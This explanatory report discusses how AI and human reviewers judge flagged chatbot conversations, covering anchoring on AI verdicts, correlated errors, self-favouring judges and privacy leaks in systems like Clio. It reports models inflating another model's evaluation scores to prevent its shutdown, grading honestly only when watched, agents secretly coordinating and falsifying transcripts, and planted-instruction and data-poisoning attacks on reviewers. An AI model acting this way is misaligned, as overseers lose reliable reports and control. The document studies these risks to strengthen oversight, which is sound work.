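Whether people see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own does not always matter. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult cases with an AI system. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it would seldom have lowered their scores. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, although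 its instructions told it to analyse the case before considering them. Its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the prompt included the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it did not.

A visible verdict can also help people notice problems. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for errors in how they showed the product. With an AI judge's findings on screen, they marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without the findings marked 26% on average. One person who reviewed them both ways marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

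Some of the extra marks were probably real errors that people had overlooked. Others may have been false alarms that reviewers accepted, since only 46% of the AI judge's flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. Agarwaal and colleagues could not tell how many were of each kind. One reviewer worked both with and without the findings. In the session without them, the share of scenes this reviewer marked fell from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20. People who review flagged conversations without seeing an AI's findings may therefore need short shifts.

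The effort it takes to disagree also affects what reviewers accept. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a moderator can confirm a dismissal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, the form favours the dismissal.

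### How a blind second reading could work

In a blind review, the second reader works without seeing the first verdict. For flagged conversations it could run as follows:

1. The second reader gets the conversation and the policy, but not the first reviewer's verdict, reasons or highlighted passages.
2. The second reader records a verdict and the messages that support it, and the log locks the entry.
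3. The software reveals the first verdict and its reasons. The second reader can add a comment or change their mind, but the original entry stays.
4. If the two original verdicts differ, the case goes to a third reader.

Context is harder to separate from conclusions than this list suggests. If the AI reviewer found the man's remark about a thriller and the company passes on only that message, the second reader may infer the AI's verdict from the selection. Sharing the whole week's chats avoids this but exposes more of the man's private life.

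If the company sends only dismissed cases for a second reading, everyone who works on them knows that the AI reviewer dismissed them, even if its verdict is hidden. The company therefore has to mix in escalated cases and planted tests. If the second reader is another AI, hiding the verdict also doesn't prevent mistakes that both models would make anyway.

Breast cancer screening offers evidence from practice because many programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted more tests for a woman attending her first screening, second readers who could see that decision agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who could not. When the first reader saw no reason for more tests, second readers asked for them about 2.3% of the time, whether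 or not they could see the decision.

Seeing a "no" did not seem to influence the second reader, which counts somewhat against blind reading of dismissals, where a company most needs it. But screening centres chose whether to hide the first reader's decision, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected with and without blinding. They also cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs of readers caught 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, though the blinded pairs also sent more healthy women for biopsies.

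Blind reading can also measure how often the first reader misses something. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The blinded second readers recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer. The first readers had missed 82 of the 698 cancers found, or 12%. Their true miss rate is higher because both readers missed some cancers.

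### Checking an AI judge blind

A company can use the same method to test an AI reviewer against a person. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 chatbot conversations for users who insulted, threatened or manipulated the model. Their word-matching detector raised many false alarms, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample of its flags. One of the researchers then relabelled 107 items without seeing Claude's labels.

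The researcher and Claude agreed on 90.9% of profanity flags, but that figure overstates how closely their judgments matched. Claude had accepted only 11.5% of the sampled profanity flags as genuine, so a person who rejected every one would have agreed with it about 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across all the items, the two disagreed eight times, and in six of those the researcher found a problem that Claude did not.

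The check was small and covered only one of the detector's eight categories. The researcher also took the items at the top of each list rather than a random sample. Zeng and colleagues also examined 29 messages that neither the word-matching detector nor a separate moderation system had flagged, and found that four should have been flagged. A company that checks its AI reviewer this way should report agreement separately for dismissed and escalated cases, so that the many harmless dismissals do not inflate the figure.

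## Shared errors and collusion between reviewer and reviewed

Hiding the first verdict stops a second AI reviewer from copying it, but both models may still dismiss the same dangerous conversation, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The reviewer may also be judging answers that a closely related model wrote, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to check their chatbots. People sometimes call all of these failures collusion, although most can happen without the models cooperating.

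### Three explanations for one dismissal

Suppose the chatbot told the man when the lobby was likely to be unguarded, and the AI reviewer dismissed the case. Both models may have mistaken a real plan for fiction, which would be a correlated error. The reviewer may have been lenient because it had written the answer itself, or because the answer resembled its own writing. The last possibility, and the only one involving deliberate action, is that the reviewer recognised the danger and dismissed the case to protect the chatbot, perhaps after the two had exchanged messages.

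| Explanation | Evidence that would show it | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated error | The models are wrong on the same cases more often than chance predicts, whoever wrote the text | Each reviewer's original verdict, and the correct answer for a sample of cases |
| Leniency | The verdict changes when the same answer seems to come from elsewhere, or an unrelated model judges the answer more harshly | Which model wrote the answer, which one judged it, and whether both worked in the same session |
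| Deliberate coordination | Messages between the models arrange the verdict, or the verdict changes when the reviewer thinks nobody is watching | Everything the reviewer read, its tool calls, and any messages between models |

The log entry proposed earlier for the lobby case records the reviewer's version but not the chatbot's, and an auditor looking for leniency needs both. A single dismissal will rarely show whether the reviewer was lenient, because its written reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The auditor therefore has to compare many cases or rerun the same case under changed conditions. A flagged conversation may also contain text meant to sway the reviewer, in which case the user caused the error.

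### Why two 10% miss rates rarely make 1%

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful cases, and a case is closed only if both dismiss it. The share they miss together depends on how far their misses overlap:

1. Let m be each reviewer's miss rate. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss a share m × m of the harmful cases.
2. If they always miss the same cases, both miss a share m. That is m − m², or m(1 − m), more than chance would produce.
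3. The correlation ρ is the fraction of this extra overlap that actually occurs. The joint miss rate is therefore **m² + ρ × m(1 − m)**.
4. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the result is 0.01, or 1%.
5. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

In the worked example with 10 million conversations, the AI reviewer dismisses nine or ten of the 95 true flags. An independent second reviewer would catch all but about one of them. If the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch about four and miss five.

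A miss rate of 10% is also optimistic for some moderation models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both models would miss about 17% of harmful items if their errors were independent, and about 29% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Adding reviewers brings diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, n reviewers with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones and ten to 1.8, and the total never exceeds two however many are added.

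### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

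These percentages can't be read directly as rates of joint misses. A reviewer that can only dismiss or escalate has one possible wrong answer per case, so two reviewers that are both wrong on a case always agree. The relevant measure for such reviewers is how often they are wrong on the same case.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The equivalent number for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time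 in eleven.

Errors appear to be more correlated among current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The three models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of 300 safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy fell to 71%. A majority vote did not help there, since it was right only 68% of the time.

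Some of this correlation could come from wrong labels in the test data. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and each model independently made mistakes on 4% of the cases. The models would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of nearly 0.5, because all of them would usually disagree with the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among ten judges, created by running five smaller models with two styles of prompt each. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so wrong labels accounted for a smaller share of their apparent errors. A company that tests its own reviewers should have people recheck any case where all the reviewers disagree with the label.

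Bad labels are a less likely explanation when models fail on a whole category of content. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on real social media videos whose harm is implicit and spread across their parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 33% of the harmful videos, Qwen3.5-27B 17% and GPT-5.4 12.5%, while all three passed at least 95% of the harmless ones. Even if the models' misses were independent, about half of the harmful videos would get past all three. Conversations can have a similar structure, as with the bank engineer whose two questions were harmless separately but suspicious together.

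The chatbot can also share a blind spot with its reviewer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this kind of overlap in its title. The overlap matters because a reviewer is most useful when the chatbot has helped with something it should have refused.

### Leniency towards similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges without an answer key graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The researchers measured the similarity between two models by how much more their answers agreed than would be expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher grades to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between grade and similarity. The link weakened but remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

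In one example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

A judge can give similar models high grades without favouring them. Kim and colleagues explain that if a judge would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark the same answer correct when another model gives it. High grades for similar models are therefore weak evidence of leniency unless the test rules out shared errors.

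Differences in answer quality can also distort measures of a judge's bias towards its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged pairs of answers. The study compared how a family's own judge and the other judges treated the same answers from that family. All four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points. A simpler test, whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than other answers, gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so even a fair judge would have supported Qwen more on that test.

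The preference remained after accounting for human judgements of quality. Familiarity may explain much of it, since the judge gave word fragments in same-family answers about twice the probability, on average, of those in other families' answers. An AI company could run the same comparison by having an unrelated model also review its chatbot's flagged answers, then checking whether its own reviewer dismisses more of them than the unrelated model does.

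Removing the author's name does little to prevent AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written the answers reduced this bias by only about 8%. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that changed only the label on transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave better ratings to transcripts labelled as Claude's, while the effect for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. These two newer models could still prefer text that resembles their own, which a test that changes only the label may not detect.

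*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of leniency. The study tested ten models, keeping the judge and the action the same and changing only where the action appeared. Models tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new session. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe code patch. Shared error cannot explain the difference, because the same model judged the same action in both cases.

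The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and telling the model that it was the author made little difference. A company that tests its reviewer only on prepared examples could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer checks its own work. A simple remedy is to have the model review the conversation in a fresh session, with the chatbot's answers presented as material to assess.

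Leniency matters most when the reviewer has to judge the chatbot's answer as well as the user's intent. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that two small models, SmolLM2 and GLM-4, classified nearly all of their own families' replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 judged were not refusals. A reviewer with the same tendency might close the lobby case because it mistook the chatbot's answer for a refusal.

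### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models it tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes interfered with their assigned tasks to keep another model running, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with the other model but never asked it to protect that model.

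In one task, which resembled a reviewer's job, models inflated another model's evaluation scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the study. Fortune (2026) reported that some models graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they thought nobody was, a difference that a shared error would not produce.

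This behaviour was deliberate in the sense that the models acted against their instructions to get a particular result, although Berkeley RDI does not claim that they have genuine intentions. It was also one-sided, because the protected model did not have to ask for help or know about it. The researchers suggested to Fortune that the behaviour might come from a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a reviewer might be equally reluctant to get a user banned.

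In the experiments, the models also knew that a low grade would shut down the other model, whereas a reviewer of flagged conversations usually decides what happens to a user. A company can reduce the risk that the reviewer protects the chatbot by not telling it about their shared history or what a finding would mean for the chatbot. To test for this behaviour, the company could run the same cases with and without a note that a bad finding will lead to the chatbot's withdrawal. If the reviewer dismisses more cases with the note, the stated consequences are affecting its verdicts.

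Coordination among several models can leave much plainer evidence. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could establish the coordination from the messages rather than infer it from similar behaviour. These agents were not reviewing conversations, but they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. A company therefore has to create and store its log where neither the reviewer nor the chatbot can change it.

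### Choosing a second reviewer

The usual proposal is to use a reviewer from another company. This addresses a model's leniency towards its own family but does much less about shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07.

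The smaller models were also much less accurate, with an error rate of about 34%. The table uses these figures as if they were miss rates to show what each kind of second reviewer might add to a first reviewer that misses 10%.

| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Leading model from another company | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
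| Smaller open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% |

On these assumptions, the weaker model is as useful as the stronger one for catching dangerous conversations, because its mistakes fall on different cases from the first reviewer's. In the worked example, either model would catch about five of the nine or ten dangerous conversations that the first reviewer dismissed. The weaker model's disadvantage is false alarms. If it wrongly escalated 34% of the 9,900 harmless dismissals, people would have to spend about 560 hours reading nearly 3,400 more cases.

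Smaller changes to a reviewer do less to make its errors independent than changing its underlying model. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, varying only the random starting point, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Judges with different styles of prompt were no more independent than judges with the same style. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combined harmful-content detectors built on different models and raised the best score from 86.7 to 87.7 out of 100, using twice as much computation.

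Using a reviewer from a second company would mean sending that company some of the most sensitive conversations the first one holds, so the second company's staff, storage and legal obligations would matter too. Customers who chose a supplier for its promise of zero data retention may not accept this. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that warns users about problems in a chatbot's answers. By default, its auditor comes from a different company than the chatbot, so the tool also sends conversations outside, passing the latest exchange and some recent history through a relay to the auditor. Users choose to install this tool, whereas the man who asked about the lobby would have no say in who reviewed his conversation.

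An AI company could avoid this disclosure by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The open-weight model's errors would also differ more from those of the company's own model, though the company would still control both reviewers and could change either one.

An outside model may also refuse to review a case. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the AI judge's safety layer declined to assess 34 of 800 cases, so people had to label them. Refused cases should go to a person, because a company that counted refusals as dismissals could miss some of its most serious cases.

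When two reviewers disagree, a person can read the case and find out which one was wrong. Matching totals don't show that two reviewers make the same errors, since each can dismiss 10% of the dangerous cases without dismissing the same ones. Researchers can also use a second judge to check the first for leniency. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge replies from GPT-4.1, a model from the same developer, and then had a Claude model rejudge all 125 replies to harmful requests.

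Disagreements between reviewers do not reveal the cases that both miss. A company could try to estimate how many dangerous conversations both miss the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. If the reviewers are independent, the number both miss is roughly the number only the first catches, times the number only the second catches, divided by the number both catch.

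If two reviewers each miss 10% of 95 dangerous conversations and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they would catch about 81 in common, and each would catch about 4.3 that the other missed. The formula gives 4.3 × 4.3 / 81, or about 0.2 conversations missed by both, but the true number is about five. Correlated reviewers also disagree less often, so they look more reliable than independent ones with the same miss rates.

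A company can measure how often two reviewers make the same errors by testing them on cases whose answers people have already established. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of 300 harmful cases would both miss about three of them if their errors were independent and 16 or 17 if the correlation were 0.5, a difference large enough to see in one test. Some of the cases should come from real incidents, because models may recognise artificial ones. *Section 7* of the summary of Anthropic's safety document reports that more capable Claude models were better at telling real user messages from ones written by a model.

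People also need to read a random sample of the conversations that both reviewers dismissed, without seeing the verdicts, even though this takes time and reduces users' privacy. Comparing the two models' verdicts cannot replace this human review.

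## Clio and the leakage of private details from AI review

Anthropic built its Clio system partly to avoid the loss of privacy that occurs when people read users' conversations. Models read the conversations instead, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

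Unlike Clio, an AI reviewer gives a verdict on one user. But in both systems a model reads private text and writes about it for other people, and Anthropic measured how many private details got through in Clio.

### How Clio works

Clio processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The model's instructions tell it to leave out private details.
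2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. An auditor model grades each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

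Clio might group the conversation of the man who asked about the lobby with hundreds of others under the name "Get advice after losing a job". An analyst would learn nothing about him, not even that he might be dangerous. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The auditor grades text from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify one person, a 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community, and a 5 means it identifies nobody. Anthropic counted grades 1 and 2 as private and applied the auditor to three stages of a run on 5,000 conversations.

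| Stage | Share containing private information |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% |
| The small model's answers | About 1.5% |
| Group descriptions | None found |

The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. Its 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% it measured for the small model's answers, so the 1.5% is only approximate. The auditor found nothing private in the group descriptions, but the strength of that result depends on the number of groups. If they averaged 100 conversations each, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, there were about 50. By the rule of three, that leaves open a true rate of up to 6%.

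### Fewer protections for safety work

A minimum group size would hide some of what a safety team looks for, because an abusive operation may use only a few accounts. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it drops the minimum sizes and the auditor's check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. The measurements for group descriptions therefore don't apply to the runs that most resemble AI review of flagged conversations.

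In one safety run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action against users based on Clio's groupings alone.

Clio can also show which kinds of conversation a detector misses. Anthropic had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share its safety classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged conversations in which people wanted help with their CVs or discussed sword damage in Dungeons & Dragons. As with two AI reviewers, the comparison can't reveal cases that both the model and the classifiers miss.

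### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it to give outsiders some access to its data. Anthropic chose three partners: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and the AI evaluator METR. The partners wrote the research questions but did not see any conversations.

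Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the samples, all from April and May 2026:

| Partner | Sample | Group descriptions Anthropic edited or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.3% |
| METR | About 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent | 1.8% |

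Anthropic excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers. For the METR study, it also excluded people who had not agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Each partner first tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which let everyone see what kind of output to expect.

Anthropic's staff then read every group description before sharing it. They also removed descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so the percentages in the table do not show how often private details had survived. Anthropic's contracts let it review the partners' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but gave it no say over their conclusions.

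The Oxford figure leaves out one question. Anthropic withheld all the results for that question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. It recommends offering "nothing notable" as an answer. An AI reviewer's form needs the same option, or the reviewer may assign a violation to a harmless conversation.

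Before publishing the descriptions, Anthropic gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone from them. The laboratory could not identify any user, but it linked one group to a popular open-source program because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the program's text. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

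Counts can also reveal what a description leaves out. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, with 70% reported as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. The high-frustration category is withheld because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

### An attack that the auditor model missed

The Imperial team worked only from finished descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who could also add conversations designed to manipulate the models that read the data. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's illness.

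When the copy used Claude models, the attacker named the right illness for up to 39% of 100 targets, compared with 22% for guesses based only on the known facts. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description seemed to reveal the illness, answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, the cautious attacker answered for 65% and made one mistake.

Annamalai and colleagues then gave Clio's auditor 163 descriptions that had revealed an illness. The auditor failed none of them and gave the top privacy grade to more than half. Its stated reasons included that the descriptions named nobody and that age and gender were common information. But details that were harmless separately pointed to one person when combined. The auditor's 98% score in Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence that it can catch this kind of leak.

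The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. Against Claude models, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms got an answer for 26% of targets when the dataset held 1,000 conversations, 8% when it held 10,000 and 2% when it held 100,000.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August appendix, Anthropic calls such an attack possible but extremely difficult, because the attacker would not know the study's questions or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study before it runs. The appendix considers planted conversations and malicious researchers only as separate threats.

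Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's answer. In the experiment, the target's conversation was always in the data. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, any particular conversation will be absent 99.9% of the time, however many others the attacker plants. A system that reads every flagged conversation lacks this protection. It may also handle far fewer conversations, such as the 10,095 flags in the worked example. Its main defence is that outsiders do not see the output, so it matters a great deal who can read the reviewer's reports.

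Adding random noise is a more formal defence. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, a similar system that uses noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect the output. At the stronger of two settings, the cautious attacker's answers against Claude models were right 48% of the time instead of 100%. The noise also made the output less useful, and even that setting was weaker than real deployments normally use. Noise would be a poor fit for an AI reviewer, because a randomly altered verdict could get an innocent user banned.

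### How a reviewer can leak a single case

People who never open the conversation may read an AI reviewer's written reasons. If the reviewer in the lobby case quotes the man's complaint, the case file will contain the name of the manager who fired him, even though the manager may never have used the chatbot.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured how easily quotation leaks private details. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. Summaries that quoted example conversations repeated a planted string in 50 of the 52 conversation groups that contained one. Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string, and no leaks remained.

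That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the deletion rules already covered the patterns Mehta was looking for. The rules would not catch a description of someone's job and home town. A reviewer of single cases also can't rely on a minimum group size, since each verdict concerns one account.

Private details can also leak through the reviewer's tools. If the reviewer can search the web and looks up the building to check whether it is real, the search company receives the address, perhaps with a phrase from the chat. The man could also have pasted in a document containing hidden instructions for any AI that reads it, and a reviewer that followed them might send text to an outside party.

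If the reviewer keeps notes between cases, details about one user can turn up in its verdict on another. The reviewer's logs also hold sensitive information, even when they store pointers to conversations instead of the text. A company can restrict or delete notes and logs, but removing a conversation's influence from a model that has trained on it is much harder.

### Training on flagged conversations

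Anthropic lets consumers opt out of having their conversations used for training, except flagged ones. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, an annotated copy of the policy stored in June 2026, includes the clause "Even if you opt-out, we will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement". The exception applies when a conversation is "flagged for safety review", and its stated purposes are to better detect harmful content, enforce Anthropic's policies and conduct AI safety research. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic alone decides which conversations the exception covers.

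Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, the company did not train on ordinary conversations unless users reported them or opted in. It could already use flagged conversations, including to train models for its safety team. It first separated the text from the user's ID, but could reconnect them to enforce its rules. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. The company kept the exception for flagged conversations.

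The exception makes sense because detectors need real examples of misuse, and people who misuse a chatbot could otherwise opt out of having their conversations used to catch later attempts. But if an automated flag is enough to trigger the exception, most of the conversations it covers will probably be harmless, as in the worked example, and many may be about the subjects people least want to share, such as violence or self-harm.

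A name in the text of a conversation remains after the user's ID is removed. Mehta cites research in which attackers recovered exact passages, including personal information, from language models' training data. The risk is lower for a classifier that returns only a category than for a model that writes text, which could reproduce a phone number. The February 2025 policy mentioned both kinds of safety model.

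A company could train its detectors only on flags that a person has confirmed. This would keep most of the harmless conversations out of training, but detectors also learn from their false alarms, so the company would have to find or write harmless examples elsewhere. Alternatively, it could ask the wrongly flagged users for permission to use their conversations, or mask the personal details first.

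### Limits on what the reviewer can reach and write

Each of these leaks has a matching restriction, and most restrictions make the reviewer worse at some part of its job.

| Limit | Leak it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one case at a time | A faulty or manipulated reviewer exposing other users | It can miss patterns across accounts |
| No outside connections | Details in searches and messages | It can't check facts on the web |
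| Fixed-format verdict | Quotations in written reasons | Auditors get less explanation |
| Memory cleared after each case | One user's details appearing in another's case | It can repeat the same false alarm |
| Masking before review | Names and addresses in everything the reviewer writes | It may lose evidence |

Limiting the reviewer to one case at a time is especially useful against hidden instructions. If instructions in the man's document take control of the reviewer, it can reveal only material from his case, not from other people's flagged conversations.

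A strict version of this limit would have kept the reviewer from finding the man's remark about a thriller, which was in another chat. A company could give the reviewer only the flagged conversation at first and require it to request anything more, with a reason that is logged. A separate system could look for patterns across accounts, as Clio does, and pass on only the accounts that need closer review.

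A fixed-format verdict might contain a category, a severity level, the decision and the identifiers of the messages that support it. OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT restricts its output in a similar way. According to Annamalai and colleagues, its classifiers choose from preset labels, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. They agree that preset labels can leak less than free text, but warn that a rare combination of labels can still identify someone.

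Auditors need to see the reasons for a decision, as well as the verdict, to judge it. The AI reviewer can write its full reasons to the same restricted store as the conversation, with the same deletion date, while everyone else who handles the case receives only the fixed-format verdict.

### Masking, and the readers of Project Lily

OpenAI has released a small model called Privacy Filter that finds personal details in text and replaces them with labels such as "private person". It masks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A company can run it on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send the unmasked text elsewhere.

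On a public test set, after OpenAI corrected mistakes in the labels, the filter found 98.1% of the personal details, and 96.8% of what it masked was personal. Some details are still likely to get through in long conversations, which contain many of them. If a conversation has 20 and the filter has a 2% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is about one in three.

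The filter can also perform much worse on unfamiliar material. On one specialised task, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 54% before further training and 96% afterwards. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and does not make text anonymous. Its eight categories leave out illnesses, ages and jobs, the kind of facts that identified people in the attack on Clio.

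OpenAI uses a version of the filter on conversations that people read. In September, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors could not see usernames, but some prompts contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI acknowledged that such details could get past its filtering.

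According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors also saw a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, displayed above the prompt. It sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and where they might live. Masking private details in a prompt protects the user less if the reviewer also sees a profile of them, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI that receives the user's history with every case.

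Project Lily aimed to improve ChatGPT, not to investigate users, so its contractors rarely needed to know who those users were. Other companies give contractors more access to personal information. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limited this access but allowed some for projects on personalising its AI.

Unlike these readers, an AI reviewer with no lasting memory can't recognise a neighbour or talk about a case outside work. But it handles far more conversations than any contractor, so a fault in its instructions could expose details from thousands of cases before anyone noticed. Users may not know about either kind of reader. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked where it told users that people might read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after Cox's article appeared. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company must tell people about such recipients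 when it collects their data, even if the recipients cannot identify anyone.

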